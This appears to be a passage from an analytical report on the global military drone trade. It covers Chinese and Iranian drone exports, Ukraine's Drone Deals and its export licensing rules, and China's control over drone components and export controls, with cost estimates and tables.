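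2021–25: 5.6 − (0.80 × 4.2) ≈ 2.2 per cent

World arms transfers grew by 9.2 per cent between the two periods, so the volume of China's exports to everyone except Pakistan fell by about 30 per cent. Without drones, the fall might have been larger. China was the largest supplier of major arms to sub-Saharan Africa in 2021–25, with 22 per cent of the region's imports, but that market is very small. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had been the biggest buyers of China's drones, yet China wasn't among the top three suppliers of major arms to either. The Takshashila Institution's *New Trends in Arms Transfers* attributes China's limited reach to technological gaps and geopolitics, and adds that large importers looking for an alternative to the United States, Russia, France, Israel or Germany don't see China as a trustworthy partner.

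The money involved is hard to establish. AVIC's drone subsidiary in Chengdu, which makes the Wing Loong, had revenue of 3.02 billion yuan (roughly $420 million) in 2025, according to preliminary figures in 中无人机's *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026). That was more than four times its 2024 revenue but less than a fifth of Baykar's. The total doesn't separate exports from sales to the Chinese armed forces, so the increase doesn't show that exports grew.

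### Iran and the drone that Russia learned to build

Iran's main drone export is the Shahed series, which is built for one-way attacks. Iran has also sold or given away the smaller Ababil and the Mohajer-6, a reusable drone that Ethiopia and Sudan have reportedly used. Its customers are mostly states and armed groups that other exporters avoid. CNAS lists Russia, Tajikistan, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients of Iran's attack drones.

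Iran's gain in export share depended almost entirely on sales to Russia during its war in Ukraine. Iran's exports of major arms rose almost fivefold between 2016–20 and 2021–25, from a very low base. Russia took 73 per cent of the 2021–25 exports, and Venezuela took most of the rest. Assuming Russia bought nothing in 2016–20, Iran's exports to other countries grew by about a third.

That customer soon had less need to import, because it used Iranian know-how to build the Shahed itself as the Geran-2. At the common estimate of $35,000 per drone, Russia's target of up to 1,000 a day would be worth:

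1,000 × $35,000 × 365 ≈ $12.8 billion a year

This is more than Türkiye's entire defence and aerospace exports in 2025. It shows how little an original designer may earn from a successful weapon once the customer can make it. Iran would not necessarily have earned this much by exporting the drones, because it could hardly have built so many itself and Russia might not have bought them from abroad. Russia presumably gave Iran something for the know-how, but SIPRI's trade data would not include any such payment.

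Iran doesn't seem to have received many major weapons in return. Russia was its only supplier in 2021–25, yet Iran's share of Middle Eastern arms imports fell from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent. Deliveries after 2025 could change this.

Under SIPRI's rules, drones that Russia builds under licence could count as Iranian exports. It is unclear whether SIPRI counts the Geran-2 this way, but Iran's 0.3 per cent share is too small to include much of what Russian factories have made. The first Iranian deliveries, made in 2022, will drop out when SIPRI's five-year period moves to 2023–27. Unless Iran finds other large buyers, its share will probably fall back.

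Russia may also become a competitor. In January 2026 its Orion-E drone appeared at an Ethiopian air force exhibition, apparently the first export of a Russian MALE drone, according to Drone Wars. Ethiopia had earlier bought Iran's Mohajer-6.

### Does licensed production erode the seller's lead?

Many buyers now ask to build drones at home, though Russia is the extreme case. Between 2001 and 2023, more than a third of the drone transfers made by Türkiye, Israel and Iran came with, or were soon followed by, a joint-production or investment agreement, compared with 15 per cent of China's and 2 per cent of those made by the United States. Baykar has agreed to co-produce the Akinci in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 Türkiye announced a contract for a plant in Kazakhstan to make the Anka, and in September Serbia opened a facility to assemble Israeli drones.

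A seller that licenses a drone design can lose control over how it is developed. Russia built an Israeli reconnaissance drone under licence as the Forpost, and later developed an armed version for use in Ukraine. Analysts suspect that Pakistan's first armed drone, the Burraq, was a Chinese CH-3 produced under licence. Pakistan used it in strikes in 2015 but still went on to import CH-4s from China and then TB2s and Akincis from Türkiye.

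The difference probably depends on how much the buyer can make without help. The Shahed is simple enough for a large industrial state to learn to build entirely by itself. A MALE drone needs good sensors, a reliable engine and satellite communications, so a country that assembles one may keep buying those parts, and later the next model, from the original seller. Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan are more likely to end up in this position than in Russia's. The exporter still loses some factory work and income by licensing production, but it may also win an order that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Because SIPRI credits licensed production of major arms to the licensor, a seller's recorded export share could stay the same even as more of the money stays in the buyer's country.

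### Do drone buyers go on to order other weapons?

A cheap drone could be worth much more to the exporter than its price if it led to many more purchases. In 83 per cent of its drone sales between 2001 and 2023, Türkiye also sold the buyer electronic warfare equipment, either at the same time or within the next three years. All of its drone customers also bought Turkish systems for defending against drones. For China, the figures were 51 and 85 per cent.

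Customers have practical reasons to stay with one supplier. Only Turkish companies make the guided micro-rockets that fit some Turkish drones, and buyers need Turkish help to maintain the optics and upgrade the software. Crews trained on one Baykar aircraft can switch to another more easily than to a non-Turkish one. Many countries have bought a TB2 and then an Akinci, which fits this pattern.

Sales of crewed aircraft would noticeably raise a country's share of world exports, but China and Türkiye sold few to their drone customers within three years of the drone sale. The United States followed 60 per cent of its drone sales with a sale of crewed aircraft. This is probably due more to its customers than to its drones, because nearly half of its drone transfers went to NATO allies, many of which fly American aircraft anyway.

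The same problem affects the Turkish and Chinese figures. A jammer that arrives two years after a drone may have been part of the same deal, or the two governments may simply have been growing closer. Pakistan was a major customer for Chinese weapons long before it bought Chinese drones. Drone sales can also prevent other sales. Serbia planned to buy TB2s but angrily cancelled after Türkiye supplied them to Kosovo, and has since turned to Israel.

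### Drones or wider demand?

Türkiye's exports of major arms grew by 122 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, but this growth was not exceptional. Seven of the 25 largest exporters more than doubled their volume, including Italy, Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which are not known for selling drones. Demand was strong for many kinds of weapon. Zubaida Karim, a SIPRI researcher quoted by The Jerusalem Post, says Middle Eastern arms companies benefited from demand for air defence systems and ammunition as well as drones.

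The evidence that drones increased exports is nevertheless stronger for Türkiye than for the others. Only 8.4 per cent of its arms exports went to Ukraine, compared with half of Denmark's and more than a fifth of Norway's and Belgium's. Many of its customers were in regions where total arms imports fell, by 13 per cent in the Middle East, 20 per cent in Asia and Oceania, and 41 per cent in Africa. To more than double its exports, Türkiye therefore had to take business from other suppliers or sell to countries that had previously bought little, and the TB2 helped it do both.

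Sub-Saharan Africa is probably the clearest example. Türkiye supplied 11 per cent of the region's major arms imports in 2021–25, only slightly less than Russia, and Drone Wars lists Turkish drones in twelve countries there. But the region accounted for only 2.2 per cent of world arms imports, so Türkiye's sales there were about 0.2 per cent of the world total. South Korea's sales to Poland, mostly of traditional weapons, were 1.7 per cent of the world total, nearly as much as all of Türkiye's exports.

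## Can Ukraine turn its wartime drone industry into an export industry?

Ukraine has become one of the world's largest drone producers, but by late 2026 it had exported very few. Foreign governments are interested, so the main obstacles seem to be the war and Ukraine's own export rules. If cheap drones can turn a mid-sized economy into a leading arms producer, this should happen first in Ukraine, whose economy is only about $210 billion.

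### Output, capacity and money

Ukraine makes more than 4 million drones a year and could double that with enough funding, according to Euronews' *Ukraine launches 'transparent mechanism' allowing partner countries to buy weapons, Kyiv says* (2026). It has more than a thousand defence companies, though not all make drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine prepares for first weapons export* adds that fewer than half were ready to go through the export permit process.

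The number of drones Ukraine makes gives an exaggerated impression of what it could earn from exporting them. *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* (Laichter, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian army unit ordered 55 small FPV drones in June 2026 for about $513 each. If all 4 million drones cost that much, a year's output would be worth about $2.1 billion, a fifth of Türkiye's defence and aerospace exports in 2025. The true value must be higher because long-range drones cost far more.

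Estimates of the whole arms industry's capacity are much larger. *Exports under special supervision* (2026), by the Polish research centre OSW, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry expected capacity to reach around $50 billion in 2026, while the state would buy no more than $13 billion of weapons. dev.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers has finally launched a mechanism for the export* puts the state's orders at $15 billion. On either figure, at least 70 per cent of the capacity would be idle. The capacity estimates describe what factories could make if someone paid for it, and they may be optimistic because they come from a government that wants foreign investment.

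Ukrainian drone makers' main customer is the state, which can't easily spend more when military spending is already about 40 per cent of GDP. Charities and private donors used to matter more. The jammer maker Kvertus sold about 80 per cent of its products to charities and businesses in 2022, but by 2024 state orders made up 85 per cent, according to Business Censor's *Government expands arms export opportunities*. Army units can also order drones directly from manufacturers through a defence ministry website.

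When Ukrainian officials speak of exporting a surplus, they mean weapons that the army needs but the government can't afford. General Oleksandr Syrskyi said in September that supplies had met only 15–20 per cent of the armed forces' needs in the first half of 2026, according to a headline on LB.ua, the site that published *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026).

### From an export ban to Drone Deals

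After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's leaders kept almost all domestically made weapons for their own forces. OSW describes this as an informal export ban. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up* that the law required the industry to deliver its entire output to the armed forces.

In 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky proposed selling surplus weapons abroad and spending the profits on weapons Ukraine urgently needed, according to The Kyiv Independent. He also discussed a drone sale with President Trump, but they didn't reach an agreement. The Ukrainian government announced in October 2025 that controlled exports would resume, but the commission that has to approve them wasn't meeting, and Zelensky didn't appoint its members until 10 February 2026. The commission then approved the first licences, according to sk.ua's *Ukraine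 launches controlled arms exports*.

Zelensky's government built the new export policy around **Drone Deals**, which are agreements between Ukraine and another government. Each lasts ten years and has four parts, according to РНБО's *Drone Deal*, published by Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council:

- **Advice and training:** Ukrainian military specialists advise the partner's forces.
- **Sales:** Ukrainian companies export weapons that have seen combat.
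- **Joint production:** companies from both countries make weapons in Ukraine or in the partner country.
- **Special projects:** these include cyber defence, satellites and the protection of power stations and other infrastructure.

In return, Ukraine gets investment and technology, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*. A Drone Deal is closer to permission for companies to start negotiating, and doesn't commit the partner to buy a particular number of drones.

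Ukrainian institutions have counted the deals differently. The defence ministry listed three at the end of June: the Netherlands, Lithuania and Latvia. The security council counted six on 2 July. The difference may be that the ministry's list has no Middle Eastern states, although Reuters reports that some have signed. On 7 July Zelensky announced agreements with Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands and put the total at nine, according to Ya Libnan's *Ukraine’s Zelenskiy signs ‘drone deals’ with three EU countries* (2026). The ministry had already listed the Netherlands in June, perhaps because it counted a deal that was agreed but not yet formally signed.

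Norway has also signed a deal (Первак, *Україна і Норвегія підписали Drone Deal*), and the security council's news for September mentions one with Finland. If neither country was among the nine, the total is at least eleven. Ukraine and the EU agreed the terms of a further deal in July (Костенко, 2026, *Україна та ЄС підпишуть Drone Deal*).

### How a company gets a licence

Under the ordinary procedure, a company applies to the State Export Control Service, which consults the defence ministry and the security agencies before the commission decides. This takes up to 90 days, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine controlled weapons export procedure* (2025). Companies registered in Defence City, a special tax and legal regime, can get a preliminary permit in 15 days, but C4ISRNET's *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (2026) notes that the commission still reviews their applications.

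On 1 July 2026 the government approved a fast track, Resolution No. 875, which allows a company to skip the commission and get an answer within 30 days. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- The buyer's country has a Drone Deal and is on a list that the foreign ministry approves every quarter.
- The contract is worth more than 15 million hryvnias (about $340,000), unless it is for components.
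- The defence ministry has adopted or officially catalogued the product.
- The product isn't on the ministry's list of goods too critical to export.

Before it applies, the company must pay a fee of 20 per cent for finished products or technology, or 30 per cent for components. If a security agency objects, the application goes to the commission. If an agency doesn't reply in time, that counts as approval. The buyer's government must promise not to pass Ukrainian technology to anyone else without Ukraine's consent. If a partner uses the technology to make weapons for a third country, Ukraine's budget receives 20 per cent of their value.

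The fast track produced no permits in its first three months. The State Export Control Service told Laichter on 16 September that there were "no mechanisms or instruments for the practical implementation" of it. The government hadn't finished the list of eligible countries or the list of critical goods, so companies couldn't tell which sales would qualify. LB.ua reports that the commission also stopped work for just over a month in the summer, when a new secretary took over the security council.

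Every permit up to that point had therefore come through the older procedures. Davyd Aloyan, who became head of the commission in September, said it had reviewed more than 400 applications since February and approved over 90 per cent of them. РНБО's *Президент затвердив оновлений склад Міжвідомчої комісії з питань військово-технічного співробітництва* adds that just over 18 permits were for the sale of finished products. That is about one in twenty approvals, if the council counts them in the same total. The rest presumably covered things like components, technology and samples.

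Aloyan's figures suggest that outright refusals are not the main problem, though some companies may not apply if the rules make a sale unprofitable or the buyer won't wait. About 80 applications were pending in early October. Aloyan said the next steps were to meet that month and then revise Resolution No. 875. It is unclear whether a revised version had taken effect by December.

### What Ukraine has actually sold

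News reports often treat agreements, permits and sales as if they were the same thing. The public evidence looks much thinner further down this table:

| Stage | What has happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between governments | Nine Drone Deals by 7 July 2026, probably eleven by the end of September | No purchase commitments published |
| Permits | Just over 18 for finished products by early October | Not published |
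| Contracts | Up to ten small ones by late August; two NATO tenders won by November | Not published |
| Deliveries | 2,000 attack drones to the United States by July | Not published, but perhaps about $9 million |
| Payments received | No official total | Not published |

Ihor Fedirko, head of an arms manufacturers' association, gave the count of up to ten contracts in LB.ua's *Five flaws in Ukraine’s arms export decree* (2026). He counted only private companies' contracts and was arguing for looser rules. Still, his figure is fairly consistent with the official number of permits, since some permits came later and not every permit leads to a sale.

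**The United States** is the clearest case of an actual delivery. In early July the Ukrainian company F-Drones announced that it had shipped 2,000 F10 attack drones there (Hrazhdan, 2026, *Ukraine’s F-Drones Cross Ocean in First-Ever US Export*). It had won the contract by coming sixth out of 25 in the first phase of Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition for small attack drones. Its export permit was the first Ukraine had issued for finished combat drones.

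The price of the shipment isn't public, but at the $4,500 per drone that Drone Dominance has set for drones of this general kind, it would be worth about $9 million. The shipment contained about 0.05 per cent as many drones as Ukraine makes in a year.

Later American orders could be larger. On 22 July, the United States and Ukraine were reported to have signed a statement of intent that would let Ukraine send drones for testing and might lead to joint production (Raufoglu, *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*). The same day, an anonymous source told Reuters that six Ukrainian companies could export about 100 drones each. At $4,500 per drone, those exports would total about $2.7 million.

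Drone Dominance plans to spend $1 billion over two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine agrees to export drones to US for Pentagon plan, source says*. Even if Ukrainian companies won all of it, they would earn $500 million a year, or 5 per cent of Türkiye's arms exports in 2025. They will have to share the money with many American competitors and with foreign partners. Ukraine's Skyfall and Britain's Skycutter jointly produced the drone that won the first round.

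A wider drone defense agreement with the U.S. could matter more than the competition. In September, sources told CBS News that Ukraine was ready to sign one (*Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S., sources say*), but no signature seems to have been publicly confirmed since.

The most recent success was with NATO. In November, Alyona Hetmanchuk, the head of Ukraine's mission to NATO, announced that two Ukrainian companies had won NATO tenders (Safronov, 2026, *Two Ukrainian Companies Win NATO Tenders for the First Time*). NATO's procurement agency had created a special arrangement that lets Ukrainian companies compete. The announcement is encouraging, but the reports don't name the companies or say what they will supply, so it isn't evidence of large drone exports.

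SIPRI's data can't yet show whether the new policy works, because they cover only the years before the commission resumed work and leave out small reusable drones. Ukraine accounted for 0.3 per cent of major arms exports in 2021–25, and its export volume was 66 per cent lower than in 2016–20. The exports left out of the data can't have been large while Ukraine was keeping almost everything for its army, and the contracts reported so far in 2026 are small too.

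### Why Gulf states wanted Ukrainian interceptors

The war with Iran gave Ukraine its best opportunity to sell weapons abroad. In 2026 Gulf states had to defend against Iranian strikes, while the fighting strained American missile stocks. Ukraine had spent years shooting down Russia's version of Iran's Shahed drone and had developed small interceptor drones to do it. These cost far less than air defence missiles, so a country can afford to use them against large numbers of cheap drones.

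Ukraine wanted more than money for its interceptors and expertise. Fortune (2026) reports that it hoped to exchange them for advanced weapons that it can't make itself. Zelensky has particularly sought better defences against Russian ballistic missiles. Such an exchange could greatly improve Ukraine's security without producing much export revenue.

It is unclear how much equipment the Gulf states received. CBS News reports that Ukrainian technology helped to defend American bases in the Middle East, but this could include loans and advice as well as sales. Ihor Fomenko, who leads an employers' federation of more than 700 defence companies, thinks Ukraine missed the opportunity. He says states on the Arabian peninsula were keen to buy interceptors in the spring, but Ukraine had no workable export rules, and demand then fell as technology advanced (УНН, *Украинские производители оружия рискуют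 потерять международные рынки из-за новых правил экспорта*, 2026).

Fomenko wants the government to suspend Resolution No. 875 or parts of it, so he has a reason to stress the losses. But his account is plausible, because a state under attack won't wait months for a licence, and drone designs become outdated quickly.

### Can companies make money from exports?

Ukraine's drones are cheap partly because the government limits profits on state orders to 25 per cent of production costs. If the $513 drone earns the maximum profit, it costs about $410 to make. Selling it abroad at the same price, with the 20 per cent fee, would leave:

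$513 − (0.20 × $513) ≈ $410

The company would make no profit. An exporter of finished drones therefore has to charge 25 per cent more than its costs to break even, and an exporter of components has to charge 43 per cent more (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

The fee matters much less where foreign prices are high. A company that got the Pentagon's price of $4,500 for a drone would keep $3,600 after the fee, which is several times what the Ukrainian army pays for a drone with similar main specifications. It would also have to pay for shipping and certification, and perhaps for more expensive parts to replace the Chinese ones that many Ukrainian drones use.

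Components face tougher competition. Anastasiia Mishkina, who runs the industry association Tech Force in UA, gave Laichter the example of a sensor that costs $120 to make in Ukraine, while a Chinese equivalent sells for $150. If the Ukrainian company matches that price, the 30 per cent fee leaves it with $105, less than the sensor cost to make. Fedirko adds that the fee also applies to engines and thermal cameras that civilian customers could use.

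Drone makers also take a risk by paying the fee in advance. On the smallest contract that qualifies for the fast track, a company would pay about $68,000 before learning whether it could export, and Fedirko says there is no clear way to get the money back after a refusal. The minimum contract size also makes cheap drones harder to sell. A buyer would need to order more than 660 drones priced at $513 each, but foreign armed forces usually want a few for testing first.

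There is a reasonable case for some kind of fee, because the money goes to a special fund for the defence industry and the state could use it to buy weapons it can't otherwise afford. But the state collects nothing if the fee prevents the sale. Fomenko proposes a fee of 5–7 per cent for drones and jammers and 1–3 per cent for armoured vehicles, which the company would pay after completing the contract. Fedirko would also accept payment in stages.

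### Front-line needs and factories abroad

The army's needs come first even when a company has a foreign buyer. The government can refuse an export permit if a state customer plans to buy the same product, or suspend an existing permit for up to 30 days. A company can avoid this by guaranteeing that it will also fill the state's order. Fedirko accepts the army's priority but wants the state to commit to a quantity, a date and funding when it blocks a sale. Without that commitment, a company could lose a foreign customer and still not get an order from its own government.

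Officials also worry about losing control of the technology. Zelensky has said the export rules should stop Ukrainian weapons from ending up in Russian hands. He has also criticised companies that started making interceptors abroad "behind the state's back". This position is difficult to enforce because some companies that moved production abroad after 2022 are, according to OSW, major suppliers of the long-range drones Ukraine uses against Russia.

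In October 2025, 51 per cent of Ukrainian drone makers were considering moving abroad, and about half of those preferred Poland. Security was a reason for 89 per cent and export restrictions for 61 per cent, according to OSW. Looser export rules would therefore remove only part of the incentive to leave while Russia can still bomb factories in Ukraine.

Production abroad doesn't always mean exports. Frontline Robotics has a joint venture with Germany's Quantum Systems that mainly makes Linza drones for Ukrainian troops. Frontline earns money from the technology transfer, while much of the factory work takes place in Germany. TAF Industries, a large FPV maker, has signed preliminary agreements for joint ventures with two German companies and a Polish one. Fedirko counted only one Ukrainian joint venture abroad that was operating by August.

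The four companies that Business Censor interviewed mostly saw foreign partnerships as a way to keep supplying the front, more than as a way to reach new markets. None had used the fast track. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline warned that the European market is 27 markets with separate regulations and certification requirements, and a Ukrainian permit doesn't remove those barriers. Frontline already has trouble finding engineers and safe premises.

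### What happens when the war ends?

Ukrainian officials expect exports to become a lasting industry. Rustem Umerov, then secretary of the security council, predicted profits of several billion dollars a year, and Zelensky has said that arms could eventually become as important to the economy as agriculture. Sales of $3 billion, for example, would make Ukraine a significant exporter but not a leading one, since Türkiye exported more than three times as much in 2025.

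A ceasefire would help exporters in some ways, since the army would need fewer drones, companies could rebuild with less fear of missile strikes, and the government would have less reason to hold back exports. Vadym Ivchenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, told Adamowski that besides ordinary drones, the country could sell naval drones, missiles and battlefield software. These would probably be harder for buyers to copy than an FPV drone and could bring in more money per sale.

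But peace would also reduce the domestic orders that keep the factories running. Fomenko fears that continued limits on exports could cost Ukraine engineers and production skills, and a sudden fall in army orders would make that loss worse. Ukrainian designers would also lose the feedback from the front that keeps their drones up to date. European partners would have learned, under ten-year agreements, to make many of the same products.

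OSW warns that strict export licensing could favour companies close to the authorities and concentrate the market in their hands. Fewer, larger companies might find it easier to finance certification and fill large foreign orders, but they might also be less inventive than the many competing manufacturers that made Ukrainian drones attractive to foreign buyers.

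## Who controls the parts that drones are made from?

China controls the parts, at least for small drones. According to *The Drone Supply Chain War* (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, 2025), nearly every drone on either side of the war in Ukraine contains materials or components from China. This gives China considerable power over who can build small drones and how quickly, but it probably earns fairly little from the parts, and it has less power over larger drones.

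### What goes into a small drone

The FPV drone that a Ukrainian army unit bought for $513 in June 2026 cost at least $410 to make, if its maker kept to the legal limit on profits. The table divides that $410 among the main parts. The prices of the motors, frame and propellers come from AviationNews.eu's *Inside the Making of a Modern FPV Drone* (2025), the battery price from Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* (2025), and the price of the flight electronics from Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a RUSI study of supply chains. The last row is the remainder.

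| Part | Price | Share | Main producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery pack | $110 | 27% | China, South Korea and Taiwan for cells; Ukraine for many packs |
| Flight controller (with its processor) and speed controller | $70 | 17% | China, with some European and Japanese chips |
| Four motors | $60 | 15% | China |
| Frame and propellers | $39 | 10% | Ukraine for most frames, from imported carbon fibre |
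| Camera, radio, video link and assembly | $131 | 32% | China for most cameras; Ukraine for some radios |

These shares are rough because the prices come from different sellers, and the motor price is for a drone with five-inch propellers. Bigger drones need more expensive motors. Adding a good thermal camera would change the shares completely, since high-end infrared modules cost more than $1,500 in the United States by mid-2025.

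The table can also be used to estimate the most China could earn from parts for Ukraine's small drones. If China made every part of the 4 million drones that Ukraine builds in a year, and all of them were this cheap, it would earn about $1.6 billion. That is less than the $2.2 billion that Baykar alone exported in 2025. Sales to Russia and parts for larger drones would add to China's income, but Ukraine already makes some of the parts itself. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, reports that Ukrainian firms make 85 per cent of frames and housings, 50–70 per cent of communication and control equipment, and up to 25 per cent of motors, flight electronics and thermal cameras. These firms often assemble the parts from components made elsewhere, so even these parts may contain Chinese components.

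### From motors to magnets

A drone motor turns because the current in its coils pushes against permanent magnets. Almost all drone makers use magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, which are strong for their weight. Ferrite magnets are cheaper but too weak. Snake Island Institute reports that China refines 98 per cent of the world's rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, and makes more than 80 per cent of neodymium magnets. China made about 300,000 tonnes of these magnets in 2024, while the United States made almost none.

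Making drone motors outside China shifts the dependence from the motors to the materials and machines used to make them. Motor-G, a Ukrainian company that may have Europe's largest drone motor factory, still gets its magnets, copper wire and winding machines largely from China or other foreign suppliers. In 2024 another Ukrainian company, Vyriy Drone, tried to build an FPV drone with no Chinese parts. It replaced most of the Chinese parts, but not the magnets or some of the electronics.

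Drones don't need many magnets, though. Tollast and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimate that all the drones Ukraine and NATO have said they will buy could require about 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is 0.2 per cent of China's output in 2024, but almost 30 per cent of the 2,000 tonnes Europe expected to make in 2025, and Europe's first orders were for carmakers.

### From processors to chip factories

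The processor on a flight controller uses data from the drone's sensors to set the speed of the motors. One common family is the STM32, designed by the European company STMicroelectronics and used on both Chinese boards and boards that meet American purchasing rules. STMicroelectronics has expanded chip production in China to keep its costs down, so a European-designed processor may come from a Chinese factory. China also has its own comparable chip, the AT32.

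None of this requires the most advanced chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes another suitable processor, the RP2040, with a 40-nanometre process that is many years old. China's advantage in such chips is mainly cost. Tollast reports that a similar factory in Taiwan costs 20 per cent more to run. There are also a few odd bottlenecks, such as the AT7456E, a cheap chip that overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video. Only China makes it, because the market is too small to attract other manufacturers.

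Buyers often can't tell where their chips come from. In a 2024 survey of 200 companies, 44 per cent couldn't say whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

Drones that recognise targets also need a more powerful computer. Many use boards from the American company NVIDIA, though some Russian drones use Orange Pi boards from China. More autonomy could therefore shift some of drone makers' dependence from China to American designers and Taiwanese factories.

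### Civilian customers paid for the factories

China's drone industry grew by selling to photographers, farmers and surveyors, whereas fighter industries grew on government money. AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026) puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the world drone market at more than two-thirds. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use. Carmakers helped too, because small drones can use the same kind of battery cells as electric cars, and their motors need the same kind of magnets.

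Civilian sales lower the cost of each part by spreading a factory's fixed cost over more units. Suppose a motor factory costs $10 million and armed forces buy a million motors from it. The factory adds $10 to the cost of each motor, which is a lot for a part that sells for $15. If civilians buy another nine million, it adds only $1. A producer that sells only to armed forces would need military orders for ten million motors to match that.

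Chinese makers also had decades to learn how to produce large numbers of identical parts. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that anyone can build a motor, but building 10,000 identical ones at a low price is much harder. State support and price-cutting probably also helped. Tollast mentions allegations that Chinese companies dumped drones and parts on the world market in 2015, cutting prices by 70 per cent.

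Military buyers can still account for a large share of demand for a single product. Ukraine reportedly bought 60 per cent of DJI's output of Mavic quadcopters in 2023.

### China's export controls

China's government has tightened its controls step by step since 2023, but suspended some during trade talks with the United States. The earlier entries below come from Snake Island Institute. The later ones come mainly from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) and Wu and Leung's *China announces countermeasures against Washington* (2026).

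| Date | Control |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Ban on sending long-range drones over 7 kg to Russia or Ukraine |
| September 2023 | Licences for drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment |
| September 2024 | Restrictions on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras |
| 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; suspended until 27 January 2027 |
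| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and some neodymium magnets; still in force |
| October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls; suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| August 2026 | Case-by-case review of drones, key parts and technology going to the United States |
| November 2026 | New thresholds for drones, engines, motors and radios |

The suspensions help American arms makers less than they seem to, because China still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users. The August measure was a response to American restrictions, including a ban on importing Chinese drones, so both governments are now trying to limit the same trade.

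The November rules seem to affect large drones more than small ones. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, lists aircraft engines of more than 16 kilowatts among the items that need a licence, along with autopilots designed for drones. For electric motors the threshold is 3 kilowatts, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. FPV motors are probably well below that. Military Machine's *The Anatomy of an FPV Attack Drone* describes batteries of up to 22.2 volts and 1.8 amp-hours that last at least four minutes, which gives:

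22.2 V × 1.8 Ah ≈ 40 watt-hours

40 watt-hours ÷ (4 ÷ 60) hours = 600 watts, or 150 watts per motor

A motor draws much more than this average at full throttle, but the average is far below 3,000 watts. The autopilot rule could still cover some FPV flight controllers.

The engine rule matters more for Russia. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that the rule covers some of the engines in the Shahed-type drones that Russia assembles at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, thanked China for the rules but said they leave out some critical parts. The rules took effect only on 18 November, so it is too early to know how strictly China will enforce them.

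### Prices and deliveries

China's export controls have made drone parts scarcer and more expensive in Ukraine. By February 2024 Ukrainian drone makers found Chinese flight controllers very hard to get, and some parts had tripled in price. By mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking at least double for many items, citing the cost and risk of export licences. In a Snake Island Institute survey of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, 40 per cent reported delays from China. The institute ran the survey with an industry association that wants Western investment in Ukrainian factories, so it has some reason to emphasise the problem. Ukraine's drone output kept growing despite these shortages.

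**Russia** has had an easier time getting parts from China. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, cites a Kyiv think tank's finding that Russia bought more than 3.3 million motors from one Chinese company in 2024. That is enough for about 825,000 drones with four motors each. Russian buyers have also bought whole production lines. The founder of TAF Drones was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese factory that made 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the factory. The Moscow Times cites a Bloomberg report that China now supplies nearly 90 per cent of the critical technology Russia gets despite Western sanctions, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

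Ukraine can still buy some drone parts from China. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that Chinese suppliers schedule factory visits so that Russian and Ukrainian buyers never meet. Selling to both sides is profitable, and it leaves China able to favour one of them.

**The United States and Europe** have had shortages too. RFE/RL reports that Chinese makers of motors, batteries and flight controllers reduced or stopped deliveries to both. In October 2024 China halted battery sales to Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over the company's sales to Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration batteries, according to CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*. After the rare-earth controls of April 2025, some defence contractors were offered samarium, a metal used in heat-resistant magnets, at sixty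 times its normal price. Some of the American price rises came from the United States' own duties on Chinese drones, which it raised to about 170 per cent in April 2025.

### Building drones without China

Parts from elsewhere are available, but they cost more. These comparisons are from Snake Island Institute and Tollast:

| Part | Chinese price | Price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Power transistor | $0.20–0.30 | $1–1.50 |
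| Small connector | $0.05–0.10 | Over $0.50 |
| Flight and speed controllers | $70 | Over $180 |
| Video transmission chip | – | Up to 10 times as much |
| Neodymium magnets | – | About 10 times as much |

The price gap is even wider for whole drones. A Ukrainian drone with ten-inch propellers costs about $360, while similar drones at a Pentagon competition cost around $5,000, according to vctr.media. Parts probably explain only a small share of this gap. If everything in the $410 drone cost 2.6 times as much, as the controllers do, it would cost about $1,070. vctr.media attributes much of the rest to high profit margins, slow development and licensing, and larger orders could reduce some of those costs.

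Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing Chinese parts in large numbers. It had no drone motor makers in 2023, but one company, Motor-G, began mass production in December 2024 and was making nearly 100,000 motors a month less than a year later. Ukraine's target of 400,000 drones a month would need 1.6 million motors, of which Motor-G could supply about 6 per cent at that rate. Tax rules can also make it cheaper to import a Chinese motor than to build one, because Ukraine exempted finished drone parts from value-added tax but not the magnets and other materials used to make them.

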